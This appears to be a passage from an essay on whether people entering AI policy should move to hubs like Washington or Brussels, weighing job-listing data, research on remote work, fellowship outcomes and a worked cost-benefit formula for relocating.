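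## What the evidence says about networks, short stays and cost

Both cases so far rest mostly on individual job advertisements and personal stories. Some points have firmer evidence, such as how remote work changes whom people talk to inside large companies. But no published study seems to have followed newcomers to AI policy and compared how those who moved to a hub and those who stayed at home fared, so any figure for the benefit of moving is a guess.

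### Where the jobs are

80,000 Hours has the largest collection of job data. Its *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) reports an average of 63 AI-related listings a month in 2023 and 105 a month in 2024. Most were for people with one to nine years' experience, and few were entry-level. Between March 2023 and March 2026, its job board carried 3,654 postings in AI safety and security, about a quarter of them tagged as policy. Neither set of figures is broken down by city or remote status.

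The same job board also labels employers by region. Of the 45 organisations that 80,000 Hours puts under "AI safety & policy", 22 are labelled US West Coast, 16 remote, 15 US East Coast, 11 UK and 6 rest of Europe. Many have more than one label. The category mixes policy with technical work, and the West Coast total includes technical research groups such as Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, so these figures don't show that San Francisco is the centre of AI governance work.

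A small count of policy jobs alone gives a different result. *Jobs*, a listings page for AI safety and other causes, gives a skill tag, location and date for each advertisement. Between 18 February and 5 March 2026, excluding calls for funding proposals, ten advertisements were tagged "Policy" and either mentioned AI in the title or came from an organisation that works mainly on AI. Counting an advertisement once for each place it names, seven offered Washington, two London, two San Francisco and none Brussels, while two offered remote work.

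Both remote positions, a research post at IAPS and a fellowship, also had a "Research" tag. None of the six policy jobs without that tag was remote, but one was outside the hubs. New York State's Department of Financial Services wanted a deputy director for "Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education" (the full name of the state's RAISE Act) in New York City or Albany.

An older list has a similar pattern. Wildeford's *Now is a great time to get a career in AI policy* listed jobs worth applying for in July 2025. Of the ten entries still open, five offered Washington, two London, one Brussels and three remote work. One of the remote entries was an unusual implementation job at Princeton University, which involved working with federal and state agencies for a year and travelling to Washington. Princeton wanted applicants with at least seven years' experience and an advanced degree.

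Twenty entries are too few for reliable percentages, and Wildeford works for IAPS, which hires remotely. Both lists probably undercount Brussels, because the Commission fills most of its temporary posts without advertising them. Still, in both lists Washington has more openings than any other city, and most policy jobs are not remote.

Averages may be of limited use to an applicant. Hansen, Lambert and colleagues studied job postings across the wider economy and found large differences in how often employers offered remote work, even within the same industry and occupation. Someone who wants to stay where they live may do better to look for particular employers than for a particular type of job.

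80,000 Hours could answer much of this question by publishing a breakdown of its policy listings by city, remote status and kind of work. Data on who was hired would be better, because an employer that advertises a job as "remote or Washington" may nearly always choose someone in Washington.

### Whether being nearby builds contacts

The best studies of remote work come from large companies. *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers* (Yang et al., 2022) examined the emails, calendars, messages and calls of 61,182 Microsoft employees in the United States in the first half of 2020. Some had worked remotely before the pandemic, which helped the researchers separate the effect of company-wide remote work from the pandemic's other effects. Once everyone was at home, the share of collaboration time that employees spent with colleagues in other groups fell by about a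 quarter, and their networks changed less over time.

This is the most relevant result for someone entering policy, who needs to meet people in many offices. It suggests that remote work harms loose contacts more than close ones. But Microsoft's employees had a common employer and directory, which a stranger writing to a congressional office lacks.

Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2023), in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, studied software engineers at a large American company with offices in two buildings several blocks apart. Engineers in the same building as all their teammates received 22 per cent more online feedback on their code than engineers with teammates in the other building. The difference largely disappeared when the pandemic closed the offices. Engineers who sat with their teammates also wrote less code, especially the senior ones. If the same is true of policy research,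 a junior researcher would gain most from an office, and an experienced one might get more done at home.

*Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024) reports a six-month randomised trial of 1,612 employees at a Chinese technology company. This is stronger evidence because chance decided who could work from home. Those who could do so two days a week were a third less likely to quit, and there was no sign of harm to their performance reviews or promotions over the next two years. The trial supports the part-time office rules common in British government jobs. It can't show whether fully remote work is harmless, since everyone still came in at least three days a week.

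The evidence from lobbying is more about contacts than location. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator fell by 24 per cent when that senator left office. Most of them were presumably still in Washington with the same skills, so the fall evidently came from losing one important contact, and living in the right city did not make up for it.

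None of these studies is about AI policy careers. A closer test would compare lobbyists based inside and outside a capital before and after officials' meetings went online in 2020. Senior officials at the European Commission have published their meetings with lobbyists since 2014, so a researcher could run this test for Brussels.

Simply comparing people who moved with people who did not would be misleading because the two groups differ in other ways. People who move to Washington may already be more committed to policy, have more savings or know somebody there. Some move because they already have a job offer. If, for example, 30 per cent of movers and 10 per cent of stayers found a policy job within two years, the move might account for all of the 20-point gap or almost none of it.

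Fellowships have the same problem. GovAI says its Washington fellows have gone on to work at places including the Commerce Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. But according to GovAI's *DC Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*, the fellows have included senior government officials and Senate staffers, who had good contacts before they arrived.

One way round this is to compare people who only just got into a programme with people who only just missed. They should be similar in ability and commitment, so any later difference in their careers would mostly be due to the programme. GovAI rejects thousands of applicants a year and could follow up the ones who came closest to getting in.

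The Commission's Blue Book traineeship, a paid five-month internship, would be even better suited to this. Software scores the applications, and each nationality has its own quota and therefore its own pass mark. The Commission could compare applicants just above and just below their country's pass mark. Passing only puts an applicant on a list from which the Commission's units choose, so the study would need a large sample, but more than 11,000 people apply in a typical round.

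### Whether a few months are enough

matthes, the critic of expensive cities, also thinks people overestimate what they gain from living in a hub, "especially after the first 1-3 months". The claim comes from several years of living in Oxford and from watching friends, and matthes admits that the benefit is hard to measure. It is plausible for introductions, since a newcomer can meet many of the relevant people in a small field within weeks. It is less plausible for trust, which needs repeated meetings.

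GovAI's winter fellowship in Washington fits matthes' estimate almost exactly. It runs from 18 January to 9 April 2027, and fellows must attend in person. According to GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, they receive $21,000, help with travel, a desk and weekday lunches. They spend the first two weeks exploring the field and then work on a supervised research project, alongside seminars, question sessions with policy experts and social events. The application process is entirely remote, but applicants need the right to work in the United States. GovAI does not say what share of fellows find policy jobs afterwards.

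IAPS uses an even shorter stay. Its fellowship lasts about three months and begins with two weeks in Washington, which IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship* describes as offering "many networking opportunities". Fellows can do the rest remotely. This format depends on people being able to keep up contacts from a distance once they have met, but IAPS has not published a placement rate that would test this.

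Wildeford reports that the Horizon Fellowship has a "100% placement rate" at federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. But the programme arranges these placements, which last one or two years, so the figure seems to describe the fellowship and not what happens afterwards. Wildeford says many fellows later get permanent jobs, but does not say how many. Fellows must be willing to relocate to Washington.

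Better numbers exist for the Blue Book traineeship, and they are discouraging. *EAs interested in EU policy* (2023), written by a former trainee who went on to work at the Commission, reports that between 2019 and 2022 an average of 11,215 people applied and 839 got in, or 7.5 per cent. The rate was 31.6 per cent for Estonians, 5.9 per cent for Italians and 1.4 per cent for people from outside the EU. In an informal poll of the writer's own cohort, more than 80 per cent wanted to stay at the Commission, but estimates of the share who manage it range from 5 to 20 per cent, or 42 to 168 people from a cohort of 839.

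Five months in Brussels can still be useful despite the low figure, since some trainees find work elsewhere in the city or in their own government. Those who stay usually find a job close to the unit where they trained, often because a colleague tells them about a vacancy or gets them invited to a test they must pass. *EAs interested in EU policy* therefore recommends choosing the unit carefully and having coffee or lunch with people in other units throughout the traineeship. Luck matters too, since a unit may like its trainee but have no money for a contract.

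A week's visit can teach someone a good deal but is unlikely to get them a job. In *What I learned from a week in the EU policy bubble*, Joris (2025) describes a programme in Brussels for people interested in animal welfare. Joris, who had always wanted "a career in policy/politics", realised during the week how broad that goal was and got a clearer idea of how work in the Parliament differs from work at the Commission, a lobbying firm or a think tank.

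Joris also learned that many Commission jobs require the same test, which is fairly easy to pass but hard to get invited to, so it can be worth applying for jobs one does not want to get an invitation. Someone at home could have read this online, but only if they knew to look for it. Joris thought an organised programme was probably much better than arranging a visit alone, because it gave access to so many experts.

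Visitors to Washington can get some of the same help from EA DC, the local effective altruism network. It introduces them to people who work on their subject, sets up video calls before they arrive and helps them find a desk and a room, sometimes for free. The organisers say newcomers often ask for too few meetings because they worry about wasting people's time. The organisers do not report how many visitors later found work in the city.

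To find out whether a short stay is enough, programmes would need to publish how many participants had policy jobs one and two years later, and how many of those lived in a hub. It would also help to ask participants who went home how many of their contacts still answer their emails.

### What a move costs

A simple calculation shows how much a move would have to improve someone's prospects to be worthwhile. A move pays if

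g × B > M + c × T

where g is the increase in the chance of landing the role, B is what the role is worth to the mover in dollars, M is the one-off cost of moving, c is the extra cost of living for a year, and T is the number of years. B includes higher pay and anything else the person values about the job, such as the good they expect to do.

The figure for c comes from a commenter on matthes' post who was spending a few months in San Francisco and estimated that it cost about $1,100 a month more than living outside a hub in Europe, or $13,200 a year. The other numbers are assumptions. If moving costs $10,000, the stay lasts two years and the role is worth $200,000, the total cost is $36,400 and g must be more than 18.2 percentage points. Someone with a 10 per cent chance of getting the role from home would need a chance above 28.2 per cent after moving. For a three-month stay with a one-off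 cost of $3,000, the total is $6,300 and g need only be more than about 3.2 points.

The commenter lived very cheaply, in a shared flat and on "a mix of beans, protein powder, and leftovers from the office". More than half of the extra $1,100 paid for a shared office membership. A person who wants their own flat could easily pay $2,500 a month more than at home, and a family would pay even more.

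| Stay | Total cost | g needed if B is $100,000 | g needed if B is $200,000 | g needed if B is $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years, $1,100 a month extra | $36,400 | 36.4 points | 18.2 points | 7.3 points |
| Two years, $2,500 a month extra | $70,000 | 70 points | 35 points | 14 points |
| Three months, $1,100 a month extra | $6,300 | 6.3 points | 3.2 points | 1.3 points |
| Three months on GovAI's fellowship, giving up a $100,000 salary | $10,300 | 10.3 points | 5.2 points | 2.1 points |

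The last row adds $25,000 of lost pay and subtracts the $21,000 stipend. The resulting net cost is probably too high, because GovAI provides a desk and helps with travel. A student or someone between jobs would lose no pay and could gain money overall, even if the fellowship did nothing for their career.

A three-month stay can be the better choice even if it works less well than a two-year stay. If getting the role is worth $200,000, two years are worth the extra $30,100 only if they raise the chance of getting it by at least 15 percentage points more than three months would. If matthes is right that most of the benefit comes early, two years will rarely do that. They might for a job in policy engagement, where the person hired needs long-standing contacts.

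Once someone has an offer that requires a move, refusing to move means losing the job, so g is close to 100 points and almost any job worth having justifies the cost. The employer may also help to pay, as IAPS does with its 10 per cent bonus for staff in Washington. Pay can vary even more between hubs. *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* lists a careers adviser's job at 80,000 Hours that pays $150,000 to $180,000 in Washington and $170,000 to $205,000 in San Francisco. People who move before they have an offer get neither a bonus nor higher pay while they look.

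For remote research jobs, g may be close to zero, because applicants can send the same work from anywhere. It is also small for implementation jobs filled by exam or open competition, as long as applicants can move after they are hired. It is likely to be larger where employers want experience in the city or hire through people they know.

The formula gives contacts no value if the person does not get the role, although those contacts may help with the next one. It also leaves out friends, family and the pleasure of living in a place, which will matter more than $13,200 a year to many people. Its main problem is that nobody knows g. A person can estimate c within an hour by looking up rents, but estimating g would require the kind of study of near-miss applicants described above.

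### How AI timelines change the calculation

People with short AI timelines expect that within a few years AI will be able to do most of what people can do, so they have less time to get a return on a move. If the role would be useful for half as long, B might fall from $200,000 to $100,000. Even if the person also planned to stay in the hub for only one year, g would have to be more than 23.2 points instead of 18.2, because a shorter stay doesn't reduce the cost of moving.

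Slow career plans look especially bad if AI timelines are short. During the week in Brussels, Joris decided it was not worth spending "(a hyperbolic) 20 years" building career capital at the Commission before having any real influence.

But if governments are about to make their most important decisions on AI, a job in the next two years could matter far more than the same job later. Someone who thought it mattered three times as much might set B at $600,000, and g would then need to be only about 6 points. Some jobs give junior people influence quickly. A lobbyist told Joris it was "insane" how much power 24-year-olds have as assistants to members of the European Parliament.

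A person's career stage affects which of these arguments is stronger. Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, considers scenarios ranging from human-level AI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. According to 80,000 Hours' *Our top tips for becoming a better applicant*, he thinks not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline, because a recent graduate and a senior official have very different amounts of influence now. An official with ten years of contacts in Washington could use them immediately, while a graduate who arrived with none might spend most of a short timeline getting to know people. The graduate would have more reason to look for a fellowship or a junior job with direct access to decisions than to move without a position.
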